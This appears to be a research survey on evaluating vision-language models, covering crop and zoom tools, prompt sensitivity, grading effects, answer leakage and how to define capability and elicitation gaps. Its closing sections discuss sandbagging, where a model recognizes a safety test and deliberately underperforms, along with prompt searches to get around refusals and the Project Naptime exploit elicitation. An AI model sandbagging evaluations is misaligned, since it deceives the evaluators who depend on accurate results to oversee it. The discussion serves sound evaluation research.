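### Whether the crop supplies the answer

A higher score with a tool does not prove that the model used what the crop showed. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing every crop with one of the same shape from a random place in the picture. DeepEyes, a model trained to zoom, scored 83.3% on V* with its own crops and 83.8% with random ones. Qwen3-VL-8B's score fell from 91.1% to 30.4% with random crops, partly because the model often kept requesting new crops until it reached the limit and left the question unanswered. Accuracy stayed well below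 normal even when the researchers forced an answer at that point.

They also measured how much single crops helped on V*, using the probability of the correct option minus that of the strongest wrong option. In DeepEyes, this margin rose by an average of 0.41 after a real crop and 0.36 after a random one, so most of the rise did not depend on what the crop showed. In Qwen3-VL-8B, it rose by an average of 0.20 after a real crop and hardly at all after a random one. The Qwen3-VL-8B average understates the value of a useful crop, because the margin was already above 0.95 for 64% of the crops and had almost no room to rise. The remaining crops raised it by 0.55 more than random ones did.

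*R²* (2026) similarly defines a crop as necessary only if it makes clear a relevant detail that was hard to make out in the original picture and any earlier crops. A correct answer alone does not show that the crop was necessary, because the model may have guessed the answer or already known it.

A model can fail to use a crop even when it needs one. Without a tool, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna answered "smartphone" for all three versions of the street photograph. With the zoom tool and its highest reasoning setting, Claude Haiku 5.5 still mistook the remote for a smartphone. DeepEyes zoomed in on the whole remote and wrote that the crop confirmed a smartphone. When Lin and colleagues gave it the same crop in a new conversation, it answered "TV remote". The vision encoder received the same pixels both times, so its output must have contained enough to identify the remote, and DeepEyes's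 first error arose later, in the language model.

A crop both enlarges the target and removes its surroundings. Highlighting keeps the picture at its original size, so the gains Liu and colleagues got from it in *Seeing but Not Believing* cannot come from extra detail. Making the right region stand out is therefore enough to correct some errors.

### Hidden words that appear when the picture shrinks

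Sometimes a model needs less detail. In *SemVink*, Li, Cai and Wang (2025) used an image generator to hide a word or an object in the layout of an unrelated scene, such as a city street. A person can find it by stepping back or squinting. Their benchmark has 112 such pictures, half with hidden words and half with hidden objects, measuring between 512 and 1,440 pixels on a side.

One study tested 11 models, including o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on pictures with hidden words or objects, asking what each picture contained and whether anything else was hidden in it. No model found more than 5.4% of the hidden words or objects. Telling the models to adjust the contrast and zoom in or out did not help, which is unsurprising, since an instruction does not change the pixels. Even when the question named the hidden content, the best score was 10.7%.

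The researchers then shrank the pictures to between 32 and 128 pixels, and scores rose to between 91% and 100%. o4-mini went from 0% to 100% on both words and objects, and LLaVA-1.5-7B, the oldest model, went from 0% to 91% on words and to 98% on objects. When five of the models were tested on one picture, all of them read the hidden words "New York" at 32 to 128 pixels, and none did at larger sizes. Changing the brightness and contrast almost never worked.

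The exact scores for shrunken pictures may be too high. When a direct question failed, the procedure allowed a second question that named the hidden content. If the scores include answers to these hints, some models may have merely agreed with the question. Every picture in the benchmark hides something, so it cannot measure how often models report hidden content that isn't there. But agreement alone cannot explain the jump in scores, because the same hints had almost no effect on full-size pictures.

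### Why fewer pixels can help

Suppose a picture 1,024 pixels wide contains a hidden letter 600 pixels tall, with strokes 80 pixels wide. Qwen2.5-VL divides the picture into 14-pixel patches, so each stroke is almost six patches wide, and each patch contains mostly leaves or window frames. In most of the encoder's layers, patches exchange information only within 112-pixel windows, and the letter is more than five windows tall.

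Shrinking the picture to 64 pixels wide replaces each 16-by-16 block of pixels with roughly its average. Leaves and window frames blur into an even tone, but the broad pattern of light and dark that forms the letter remains. The letter is now about 38 pixels tall and fits in one window, and a stroke is 5 pixels wide and fits in one patch.

Shrinking thus removes fine detail and also brings the letter to a scale that suits the encoder. LLaVA-1.5-7B helps separate these effects because it resizes every picture to 336 by 336 pixels, so a hidden letter reaches its encoder at the same size whether or not the picture was shrunk first, and only the fine detail differs. This model's large gain from shrinking suggests that removing detail can be enough on its own.

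Li and colleagues attribute the failures to repetition among the image tokens. They counted about 1,000 nearly identical tokens for a full-size picture and about 10 for a shrunken one. This is weak evidence, because a smaller picture produces fewer tokens of any kind. In Qwen2.5-VL, a square picture 1,024 pixels wide produces more than 1,300 image tokens, and one 128 pixels wide produces around 20.

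The experiment also does not show whether the hidden word is missing from the full-size picture's image tokens or present but unused. Unlike a new question placed after the image, shrinking the picture changes the image tokens, so it could help the model encode the word, access it, or both. Researchers could investigate this by training a probe to identify the hidden word from the full-size picture's tokens.

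### Blur and shrinking combined with other tools

*Less Detail, Better Answers* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces image detail as part of a longer procedure for Gemini 3 Pro. The model first sorts the question into a category, such as color, length or counting. It then receives the picture at about 150 pixels and picks tools for that category, such as guide lines, crops, or masks that cover the surroundings. Finally, it answers from a version of at most 80 pixels, with instructions written for the category.

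Accuracy rose from 89.5% to 95.7% on well-known visual illusions and from 66.2% to 86.2% on altered versions of such pictures. Since both scores rose, the model probably became better at telling the two kinds of picture apart, not just less ready to give the familiar answer. But the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from shrinking the pictures and how much from the tools and instructions.

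Han and colleagues did separate these parts on V*, where they removed detail by blurring the areas around the target. The full procedure scored 89.3%, compared with 80.6% without the blur, 83.8% without the tools and 85.9% without the special instructions. Blur mattered most for questions about positions, where removing it lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 76.3%.

These figures are questionable. The paper's text gives the full procedure's score on V* as 65.8%, while its tables give 89.3%. The paper also reports 58.6% for Gemini 3 Pro on its own, far below the 82.2% of the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B without tools. This baseline may have been run under poor conditions, which would exaggerate the total gain of 30.7 points.

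Higher resolution can also make small objects harder to find. With the zoom tool and its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6-Luna solved 55.6% of the ViRA-Bench sets when pictures were capped at 4 megapixels, but only 26.6% at its maximum of 30.7 megapixels. On the unaltered pictures, the share of first crops that contained the object fell from 73.8% at the lower cap to 29.4% at the higher one. An evaluator who always sends the largest picture a model accepts could therefore badly underestimate the model.

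### The model's own perception and the whole system

If a model misses a street sign in a photograph but reads it in a crop, its second answer is little evidence of what the photograph's image tokens contain. A researcher studying what the encoder retains should treat the crop as a different input.

It also matters who chose the crop. If the model chose it, the model had to find the relevant detail itself, because the tool only copies and enlarges pixels. An annotator's crop does that searching for the model, and for a question like "Is there a sign?" it gives away the answer. Other tools can replace vision altogether. According to Doshi, Google is exploring web and reverse image search for its Gemini models, which could let a model identify a building from someone else's caption.

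These distinctions matter less when we are testing what a user could achieve with the model. Anyone can easily crop or shrink a picture on a phone, and users have no reason to care which part of the system found the answer. A safety test that leaves out these simple tools imposes a limit that users don't face.

Any help given to the model must be something a user could provide without knowing the answer. A user could shrink every picture to 64 pixels, for example, but would have to know where a hidden word is to draw a box around it. A user who tries four sizes may get four different answers, so the system being judged includes a rule for choosing among them and a limit on the number of attempts.

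Giving a model a tool does not ensure that a test shows what the model can do. On ViRA-Bench at the maximum input size, Vision-OPD-9B used only about 6% more tokens with the zoom tool than without it, which suggests that it rarely zoomed. Evaluators can check this by counting the model's tool calls. Even a model that does zoom may be able to do better with training. At the maximum input size, Qwen3.5-9B's first crop contained the object in 86% of the unaltered pictures, but the model solved only 34.6% of the sets. After Lin and colleagues trained it on 3,642 further items, it solved 63.3% with the same tool.

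## How much scores move when the wording changes

Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's answers or scores vary when the same request is worded differently. For a single picture, rewording can change the answer, as it did for the two monarch butterflies. Across a benchmark, these changes can raise or lower the score, but they can also cancel out.

### Measuring prompt sensitivity

Suppose an evaluator asks a model five questions about images using three templates, each a fixed text with a gap for the question. In these invented results, 1 means a correct answer and 0 means a wrong one.

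| Item | Template A | Template B | Template C | Correct under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 of 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 of 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 of 3 |
| Score | 60% | 60% | 80% | |

The mean score is 66.7%, and scores range from 60% to 80%, a spread of 20 points. The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the mean, is 9.4 points. These figures are for the whole benchmark, while the last column is for single items.

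An evaluator who tried only A and B would see no difference in the score, even though four of the five results changed. From A to B, the model loses items 2 and 3 and gains items 4 and 5:

change in score = share gained − share lost = 40% − 40% = 0

share of items changed = share gained + share lost = 40% + 40% = 80%

The change in score between two wordings can't be larger than the share of answers that differ, but it can be much smaller. Many studies therefore also report that share, called the flip rate. In multiple-choice tests, the flip rate also counts switches from one wrong option to another, which don't affect the score.

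A stricter measure counts only the items that a model answers correctly under every wording, which here is one in five of the items. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) applies this measure to text models. GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of one set of questions correctly in their original wording, but only 25.0% correctly under every paraphrase. Adding wordings can lower this score but never raise it, so results from studies with different numbers of wordings are not comparable.

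An answer can also come close to changing without doing so. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Latent Knowledge Stability in Multimodal Large Language Models*, measure this using the model's lead, which is the score of its chosen option minus the score of a competing option. From the change in the hidden states, they estimate what fraction of the lead a new formulation removes. If D is the largest such loss to any competitor, averaged over the layers, their margin retention score is

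1 / (1 + D)

The score is 1 if the lead stays intact, 0.67 if it halves and 0.5 if it disappears. It was computed for 15 models on 19,452 facts about species and landmarks, each in six versions, including a paraphrase, a translation and one with the options reordered. A fact was included only if models from four families could answer correctly from text alone, so the scores describe how stable the models' answers are on well-known facts.

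### Similar scores from different answers

The pattern in the invented table also occurs in practice. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* paraphrased multiple-choice questions about pathology slides for four models, including Qwen3-VL and InternVL3. None of the four had a detectable change in accuracy, yet 8% to 23% of their answers changed. One was a text-only model that never received the slides, so answers can be unstable for reasons unrelated to vision. Even SlideChat, a pathology model and the most stable of the four, changed a quarter of its answers when only the sentence introducing the question varied.

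Rewording a question tends to change the result for the same minority of pictures. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues asked about the color of an object in eight ways, such as "What color is the banana?" and "Identify the color of the banana." They recorded whether the model preferred the color in the picture or the object's usual color. In three of their smaller models, each of the seven rewordings gave the same result as the baseline question 93.9% of the time on average. If the changes were spread randomly across pictures, all seven rewordings would agree with the baseline for about 64% of pictures, but they agreed for 81.7%.

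In the same test, InternVL-26B preferred the color in the picture in 55% to 57% of cases when asked "Can you tell me the color of…" or "Describe the color of…", but in more than 76% with every other wording. Qwen2-VL-72B had no comparable drop. With only 100 pictures for each model, small differences between wordings are unreliable, but a gap of about 20 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

*PSF-Med* (2026) measures how often a model's answer to a question about a medical image flips when the question is reworded, and reports that this rate differs 11-fold between models on the same benchmark. Replacing single words caused the fewest flips, and switching between asking whether a finding is present and whether it is absent, while keeping the meaning the same, caused the most. A model that answered "yes" to everything would never flip, so a low flip rate isn't always a good sign. *PSF-Med*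 flags models with an extreme bias of this kind.

### Sixty-one prompts for the same questions

In *Promptception*, Ismithdeen and colleagues tested eight open models with 1 to 38 billion parameters and two closed ones, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They used two image benchmarks, MMStar and MMMU-Pro, and a video benchmark, MVBench. They kept the words of the questions and options the same and varied the rest of the prompt, including layout, spelling, answer instructions, assigned roles, and promised rewards or penalties. The baseline prompt was "Answer with the option letter from the given choices directly."

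A trimmed mean summarizes each model's 61 scores by averaging them after dropping the six highest and six lowest. This mean was above the baseline score in five of six cases for the closed models (two models on three benchmarks), but below it in 18 of 20 cases for the open models. A benchmark that uses only the baseline prompt therefore tends to favor the open models.

The study reports deviations of up to 15%. Its full results for MMStar help show where the variation comes from. The lowest-score column excludes a prompt that told the model to act as a careless student. The last column gives the range, in percentage points, across the 11 prompts that changed only option labels, headings, the position of the instruction, or spelling and punctuation.

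| Model | Baseline | Trimmed mean | Lowest | Highest | Range, layout and spelling only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-1B | 50.0% | 43.6% | 28.7% | 51.3% | 5.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 56.0% | 55.6% | 50.9% | 59.4% | 4.9 |
| Molmo-7B | 55.9% | 53.2% | 34.1% | 56.7% | 3.4 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 68.5% | 67.2% | 59.5% | 69.6% | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o | 53.5% | 55.5% | 47.1% | 64.8% | 2.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51.5% | 53.3% | 50.5% | 63.1% | 4.3 |

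Across all the prompts, GPT-4o's scores span almost 18 points, but changes in layout and spelling account for less than 3. Repeated runs of the open models had a standard deviation below 0.3 points, so even their smaller ranges are not just noise. For instance, adding the heading "Question:" raised Qwen2-VL-7B's score by 3.4 points. But most of the large differences came from prompts that changed more than the presentation.

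Some prompts let the model write out its reasoning before it answers. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-4o scored 52.7% when told to respond only with a letter and 66.2% when told to put the letter in the last line of its response. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained about 10 points from the same change. The second instruction allows written reasoning, so the model gets more computation as well as different wording.

Changing the wording can reverse a ranking. On MMStar, the much smaller Qwen2-VL-7B beat GPT-4o by 56.0% to 53.5% with the baseline prompt, but lost by 55.5% to 62.3% with the prompt that asked for the letter in the last line. Ismithdeen and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning doesn't help open models. Their main evidence is weak, because the open models' version of "Think step by step" also included an instruction to respond only with the letter. The open models' scores under the last-line prompt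 are better evidence, because that prompt allowed reasoning and still didn't improve scores in general.

Other prompts prevented some models from giving a usable answer. The instructions often used "$LETTER" as a placeholder, and the smallest model, InternVL2.5-1B, sometimes copied it instead of replacing it with a letter. This happened when the prompt told the model to act as a politician, and its score fell by 21.3 points. Molmo-7B lost 20.5 points when the prompt ended in "(A/A/A/A)" and the model repeated that string. In these cases the models failed to report an answer, so the lower scores don't measure what they saw in the pictures.

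Under the careless-student prompt, which called for a different behavior, GPT-4o's score fell to 28.3% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's to 20.1%, while InternVL2.5-38B's only fell from 68.5% to 64.9%. The two closed models followed the instruction, and the open one mostly ignored it. A model whose score changes with the prompt may therefore be better at following instructions than one whose score stays stable.

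### Wording tests on newer models

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were superseded long ago, and there is little evidence on their successors. *PSF-Med* measured flip rates of 19.3% for GPT-5-mini and 22.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on 500 medical questions. It chose these questions because they had caused many flips across models, so the rates on ordinary questions are probably lower. Both are also small models rather than their developers' strongest.

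*AlienBench* (2026) offers only indirect evidence about the leading models of late 2026, because it uses no images and scores how novel a model's text is. Across a baseline prompt and five rewordings, GPT-6 Astra's average score ranged from 2.13 to 5.07 and Claude Opus 5.5's from 3.80 to 6.57. Opus scored higher under four of the six wordings and Astra under the other two. With ten responses for each rewording, some of this variation must be due to chance. A request for an original text also allows a much wider range of responses than a question about a picture, so these results don't show how stable the same models' visual answers are.

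### Markers of a different color

Some benchmarks draw part of the question on the picture. In the relative-depth task of BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception, markers labelled A and B show two points, and the model has to say which is closer to the camera. In *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025) replaced BLINK's usual small red circles with 16 other styles that varied in color, shape, size and labelling. They tested nine models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B.

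Marker style changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy by up to 13 points, and the largest change for any model was 21 points. Llama 4 Scout ranked above Gemini 2.5 Flash with red markers and below it with blue ones. No style was best or worst for every model. Changing the marker also changes the image tokens, so these differences could arise in the image encoding as well as in later processing.

Some changes in ranking mean little. With larger label text, InternVL3-8B rose to third place on BLINK's depth task with 77.65%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 76.47%. The published scores for this task are all multiples of 1/85, which suggests that it has 85 questions and that InternVL3-8B led by one answer. Square markers had a larger effect, lowering InternVL3-8B's score from 76.47% to 63.53%, which would be a difference of 11 answers.

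Feng and colleagues therefore built a test with about ten times as many questions and used a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random set of questions and compares two markers on the same set. A difference counts as significant if the middle 95% of the results excludes zero. Every model had at least one style that differed significantly from the default. That alone is weak evidence. With 16 styles on two tasks, a model that marker style didn't affect would have about an 80% chance of at least one significant difference if the comparisons were independent.

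Some effects are more convincing because they are large. The larger test's second task requires models to find the same part of an object in two pictures. Smaller label text lowered the accuracy of Llama 4 Scout and InternVL3-8B by more than 10 points on this task and moved Llama from third place to sixth. On relative depth, effects were typically smaller in the larger test than in BLINK, so BLINK's small size probably exaggerated the effects there.

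Even image compression that people can hardly notice changed the rankings on BLINK's depth task. The same compression produced only one change in rank on MME, which depends more on general knowledge. Evaluators who test fine visual detail therefore need to record exactly how they prepared the images.

### Variation that comes from the grading

Strict grading can also change a score. If a model answers "coat" with one template and "a coat, I think" with another, a strict grader may accept only the first, which makes the model seem sensitive to wording even though both answers name the same object.

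In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that grading methods explain much of the reported sensitivity of text models to wording. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. On multiple-choice questions, they first graded the four open models by log-likelihood, which counts the most probable option as the answer. They then let the models write answers and had another language model judge whether each one matched the reference. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 had a standard deviation across templates of 28 points under the first method and 0.5 under the second.

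They also measured whether the templates ranked the models in the same order, using Spearman's rank correlation. For K models,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [K(K² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a model's ranks under two templates. A value of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse. With four models, swapping two neighbors gives 0.8. Averaged over all pairs of templates, the correlation for the four open models on ARC-Challenge rose from 0.30 to 0.92 when a model graded the answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50, so the ranking still depended considerably on the template.

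On mathematics problems, a program that simplified formulas before comparing them gave a rank correlation of 0.96, the same as the language model judge. Log-likelihood grading remains a problem in larger models. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tested four open text models with 70 to 120 billion parameters and scored each answer option by its most favorable paraphrase. This narrowed the gap between the models' English and Spanish scores, which suggests that part of the gap came from the phrasing of the options.

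The objection explains changes in scores better than changes in single answers. Hua and colleagues had people grade the answers to 300 questions under all 12 templates. The average scores were stable, but for 27% of the questions, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA Diamond, this share was 48%.

This objection matters most for open-ended questions about images, which are harder to grade. A program can read "yes" or "no" reliably, so rigid matching cannot explain the butterfly case. It also cannot explain most of the variation in *Promptception*. Ismithdeen and colleagues used a program to find the answer letter and passed unclear responses to GPT-4o mini. Their manual check of two models found almost no misread answers, while GPT-4o's scores differed by almost 18 points between prompts. They didn't check the small models that copied placeholders, but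 a human grader could not have found an answer in "$LETTER" either.

A language model used as a judge also needs a prompt, so its verdicts may depend on how its instructions and the answers are worded. Hua and colleagues compared two judges on ARC-Challenge and found nearly the same results for most models. For answers written by Gemini 2.0 Flash, however, the standard deviation across templates was 2.0 points with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge and 0.5 with GPT-4o-mini, so the model's apparent sensitivity to wording depended on the judge. The comparison didn't test the effect of rewording the judges' instructions. The close agreement with human graders is more reassuring, at least for the models and benchmarks checked.

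### Rewordings that give away the answer

"How many legs does this dog have?" and "Count the legs of the dog" mean the same thing, but "How many legs does this five-legged dog have?" contains the answer. A new wording gives information about the answer if it would help someone who has not seen the picture answer better. An evaluator can check this with a model by asking it every version of the question without the image.

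Suppose a new wording raises a model's score from 60% to 70%, while its score without the image rises from 30% to 45%. If the model works out a share p of the answers from the picture and gets the rest right at the no-image rate g, its score is

s = p + (1 − p)g, so p = (s − g) / (1 − g)

This gives a p of 43% for the old wording and 45% for the new one, so almost all of the apparent ten-point gain comes from information in the text. The calculation assumes that the questions a model can answer from the picture are no easier to guess than the others.

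SlideChat's answers can be accurate and fairly stable under rewording while barely depending on the image, which is why a control without the image is necessary. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* reports that SlideChat answered 74.8% of questions correctly with the pathology slide and 74.4% without it. SlideChat is built on the language model Qwen2.5-7B, which scored only 43.5% without the slide. The difference of about 31 points therefore came from patterns that SlideChat learned from its training questions.

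Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, included the control in a benchmark of 540 images. For each image, they took an existing question and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new ones. Three of these drew on the existing question or on a series of simpler questions, and the fourth drew on the image alone. They tested eleven models with the images and six open models without them. The table gives the accuracy of four of the open models on the existing question and on the fourth variant, which is the hardest.

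| Model | Existing question, with / without image | Hardest variant, with / without image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.3% / 8.7% | 42.0% / 3.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 50.2% / 6.7% | 15.9% / 3.7% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 39.8% / 5.4% | 15.2% / 2.6% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 49.8% / 5.2% | 10.0% / 3.0% |

The variants that Singla and colleagues use are different questions rather than paraphrases of the existing ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the similarity of the hardest variant to the existing question at 1.31 on average, and it rated the new questions as much more difficult. Singla and colleagues nevertheless describe phrasing as the variable they control, and they interpret the lower scores as a sign that models rely on clues in the text.

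The no-image scores also count against their interpretation. From the existing question to the hardest variant, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell by 27.3 points with the image but only 4.8 points without it. Removing clues that let the model answer without the image therefore explains little of the drop. Removing clues that help only alongside the image could explain more, but greater difficulty is the simpler explanation. Human reviewers corrected 42.8% of the answers that Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied with the hardest questions, which also suggests these questions were difficult or unclear.

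The results for the larger models are uncertain. The summary table gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 a score of 31.6% on the hardest variant and GPT-5 mini 33.3%, but the scores by category in the appendix imply about 48% and 49%. The two sets of figures agree for the three weakest models in the table above. The researchers did not run the closed models without images.

A no-image score can be too low if a model refuses to answer because the image is missing. The pathology study avoided this problem by also giving models the wrong slide, and SlideChat did about as well with the wrong slide as with the right one. In the same study, moving the correct answer to a different position among the options significantly lowered accuracy. When "none of the above" replaced the correct option, SlideChat did worse than it would have by always choosing the most common letter.

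False hints test how easily text can override the image. *Promptception* included a prompt stating that option C was the answer to 70% of similar questions. With this prompt, InternVL2.5-8B scored 40.9% on MMMU-Pro, down from 49.5% with the baseline prompt. A true hint could raise scores without improving the model's use of the image.

Worked examples can leak answers less obviously. Singla and colleagues gave the models related questions about the same picture, along with the correct answers. The most useful examples were the ones Gemini 2.5 Pro had used to write the test question, which raised average accuracy by 8.0 to 18.5 points depending on the variant. The researchers conclude that the models had failed to assemble the visual evidence. But the examples supply some of that evidence as text, so the models may have needed less information from the image. Repeating the test with the examples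 but without the image would show how much of the gain comes from the text, but the study doesn't include this control.

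## What a capability is and what an elicitation gap is

GPT-4o's score on MMStar varied by almost 18 points depending on the prompt. Anyone who wants a single number for what the model can do needs a rule for choosing among these scores. Safety evaluators usually want the highest score, since an attacker can keep trying prompts. But the highest score depends on which prompts are allowed and how much effort goes into finding them, so a definition of capability has to specify both.

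### The best score within a budget

Let *M* be a model and *T* a test. *E* is the set of allowed ways to run the test. Each member *e* of this set combines a formulation with any supports, such as tools, extra computation or further training. *B* is the budget, in money, computing time or hours of work. The capability is the best score that any affordable member of *E* achieves:

C(*M*, *T*; *E*, *B*) = max score(*M*, *T*, *e*), over all *e* in *E* with cost(*e*) ≤ *B*

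If a test recorded the score *s*, the elicitation gap is

gap = C(*M*, *T*; *E*, *B*) − *s*

Three of Qwen3-VL-8B's results on NaturalBench can serve as an example, with the length of the prompt as the cost.

| Order of the prompt | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Question, image | 1 | 27.0% |
| Image, question | 1 | 35.1% |
| Image, question, image, question | about 2 | 37.4% |

Suppose an evaluator put the question first and recorded 27.0%. If *E* allows no other order, the gap is zero. If *E* allows all three orders but *B* covers only a prompt of normal length, the capability is 35.1% and the gap is 8.1 points. Doubling *B* raises the capability to 37.4% and the gap to 10.4 points. The model and the recorded score are the same in each case, so "the gap is 8 points" is incomplete without *E* and *B*. Enlarging *E* or *B* can raise the capability but never lower it, because the old options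 remain available.

The budget also has to cover the extra runs needed to find out which order works best, if that isn't already known. We can count these runs by treating the whole search as one way to run the test, and so as one member of *E*. For example, one member could be "try all three orders on 50 practice questions, then use the best one."

The maximum is the best score that any single wording gets on the whole test, which matters when different wordings succeed on different questions. In the invented example with three templates and five questions, the best template scored 80%, but every question had a correct answer under at least one template. Scoring 100% would require picking the right answer each time the templates disagreed. A hacker can do this by trying each answer, because an attack either works or fails. A person asking about a photograph usually can't check the answers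 this way, so the capability in that example is 80%.

### Maximum, average and minimum

Other questions about a model call for other statistics. The table uses GPT-4o's scores on MMStar, without the careless-student prompt.

| Question | Statistic | Score |
|---|---|---|
| How well can the model do with the best of these prompts? | maximum | 64.8% |
| How well does it do with a typical prompt? | trimmed mean | 55.5% |
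| What score does it reach whichever prompt people use? | minimum | 47.1% |

The mean describes typical performance only if people use all the prompts about equally often. Otherwise it should weight each prompt by how often people use it. The minimum measures reliability, which matters to a hospital whose staff phrase questions however they like. It also matters for safeguards, because an attacker who wants help with a weapon will look for the wording that the model refuses least often.

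None of these statistics measures propensity, which is what a model tends to do unprompted or under ordinary prompts. For example, Gemini 3 Flash can rotate a picture but does so only when asked. A test that never mentions rotation measures how often the model rotates pictures without being asked, but gives little evidence about whether it can.

The line between the two is hard to draw in general. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* offers a practical definition instead, in which a capability is an upper bound on the model's score on some measure of risk in a given deployment. This bound has to hold for whatever people, or the model itself, might do in practice, while C is only the best score within the listed means.

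### GPT-4 Turbo and Project Naptime

A well-known elicitation gap comes from computer security. In 2024, Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that includes small programs with security flaws. In the buffer overflow tests, the model has to write an input that makes a program print a score that normal use could never produce. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05 out of 1. Meta's researchers concluded that language models of the time were unlikely to greatly change how people attack and defend computer systems.

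Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically hard. Its prompt contained a program's source code and an instruction to reply with only the answer, so the model had no room to reason. Their setup, Project Naptime, gave the model up to 16 steps to reason, browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger. Software then checked whether the attack had worked. When the model had several tries, the best one counted.

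| GPT-4 Turbo, buffer overflow tests | 1 try | 10 tries | 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, rerun by Glazunov and Brand | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Project Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes this as a rise from 5% to 71% and then 100% of vulnerabilities exploited, but the figures are average scores that include partial credit. An input whose length falls in the right four-byte range earns 0.5 even if the attack fails, and every success in the reruns of the original prompt was a partial one of this kind. GPT-4 Turbo therefore went from no complete exploits in the reruns to an average of 1.00, full marks on every test, when given ten tries under Naptime.

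The extra support did not help every model. With 20 tries, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 under the original prompt and 0.21 under Naptime. On a second set of tests, which covered more advanced memory errors, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.26 with Naptime and 0.28 without it when given one try. This is why the definition takes a model's best score, even if the model reached it with less support.

A flawed test can also exaggerate a gap. On the advanced tests, GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.76 with 20 tries, but some of the programs contained an unintended, easy way to crash them. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, the score fell to 0.55.

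GPT-4 Turbo is long out of date, and the leading models of late 2026 routinely reason and use tools, so evaluators are less likely to repeat this mistake. But newer models can still have large elicitation gaps. On the 2026 benchmark ViRA-Bench, GPT-6-Luna scored 29 points higher with pictures capped at 4 megapixels than at its largest image size, using the same zoom tool and reasoning setting. If *E* included the 4-megapixel cap, an evaluator who used only the largest size would have a gap of at least 29 points.

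### Cases that test the definition

Some successes and failures are hard to classify, and most of them come down to what belongs in *E*.

The prompt "How many legs does this five-legged dog have?" contains its own answer. We can exclude such prompts by requiring every member of *E* to be a rule that turns a question and its picture into a prompt without using the answer key. The rule may still rewrite the question, enlarge the picture or add general advice.

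**A prompt that teaches the skill.** Suppose a model misreads pathology slides until the prompt includes a ten-page guide to reading them. If the people of concern could get the guide, the guide belongs in *E*, whether the skill came from the model's training or from the prompt. METR (2024), an organization that tests models for dangerous capabilities, makes a similar distinction in its guidelines. It treats a failure as easily fixable if adding the same text to every prompt, such as the current date or an explanation of the tools, would correct it. Hints specific to one task don't qualify.

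Further training makes it harder to tell whether a model already had a skill, because enough training could teach it almost anything, so the amount of training matters. In discussing how to remove capabilities from models, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that a capability is completely gone if restoring it takes about as much training as creating it in a model that never had it. By the same reasoning, if a skill appears after much less training than that, the model probably had most of it already.

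**A success that comes once in a thousand tries.** If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.001, the chance of at least one success is 63% in 1,000 tries and 95% in 3,000. Someone who can run and check thousands of attempts automatically would almost certainly succeed, but the same model is nearly useless if each attempt takes a month in a laboratory. For this reason, *model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends allowing many attempts when the threat makes them relevant, as in coding.

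With repeated tries, a score can also rise by luck. A random guesser will eventually pick the right option on any multiple-choice question, but this doesn't help a user who cannot tell which guess was right. Under CyberSecEval 2's original prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.02 to 0.20 entirely through partial credit, which the model could earn by varying the length of its input. Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off at around 0.50 with further tries.

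A model that refuses to discuss a laboratory photograph scores zero, however well it can interpret the picture. METR counts ethical refusals as easily fixable failures because a little further training would probably remove them. An attacker with the model's weights can do that training, but one who can only use the public version has to get around the refusals with prompts.

The same model can therefore have two capabilities, one for each attacker. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between the corresponding safety claims: an inability argument, that a system could not do something even without safeguards, and a control argument, that it cannot do it with the safeguards in place. A model's refusals are evidence only for the control argument.

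A model might recognize a safety test and deliberately do badly on it because a high score would lead to restrictions. Researchers call this sandbagging. C includes the model's full performance if some feasible member of *E* still brings it out. Otherwise, C is low even though the model could do the task.

For misuse, a low C may still be the right answer, because an attacker with the same means would get the same poor results. This reasoning fails if the model holds back only when it recognizes a test, because it would then not hold back on an attacker's real requests. It also fails if the danger comes from the model acting on its own, because then nobody has to elicit anything. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues considered the leading models very unlikely to be capable of deceiving testers by holding back.

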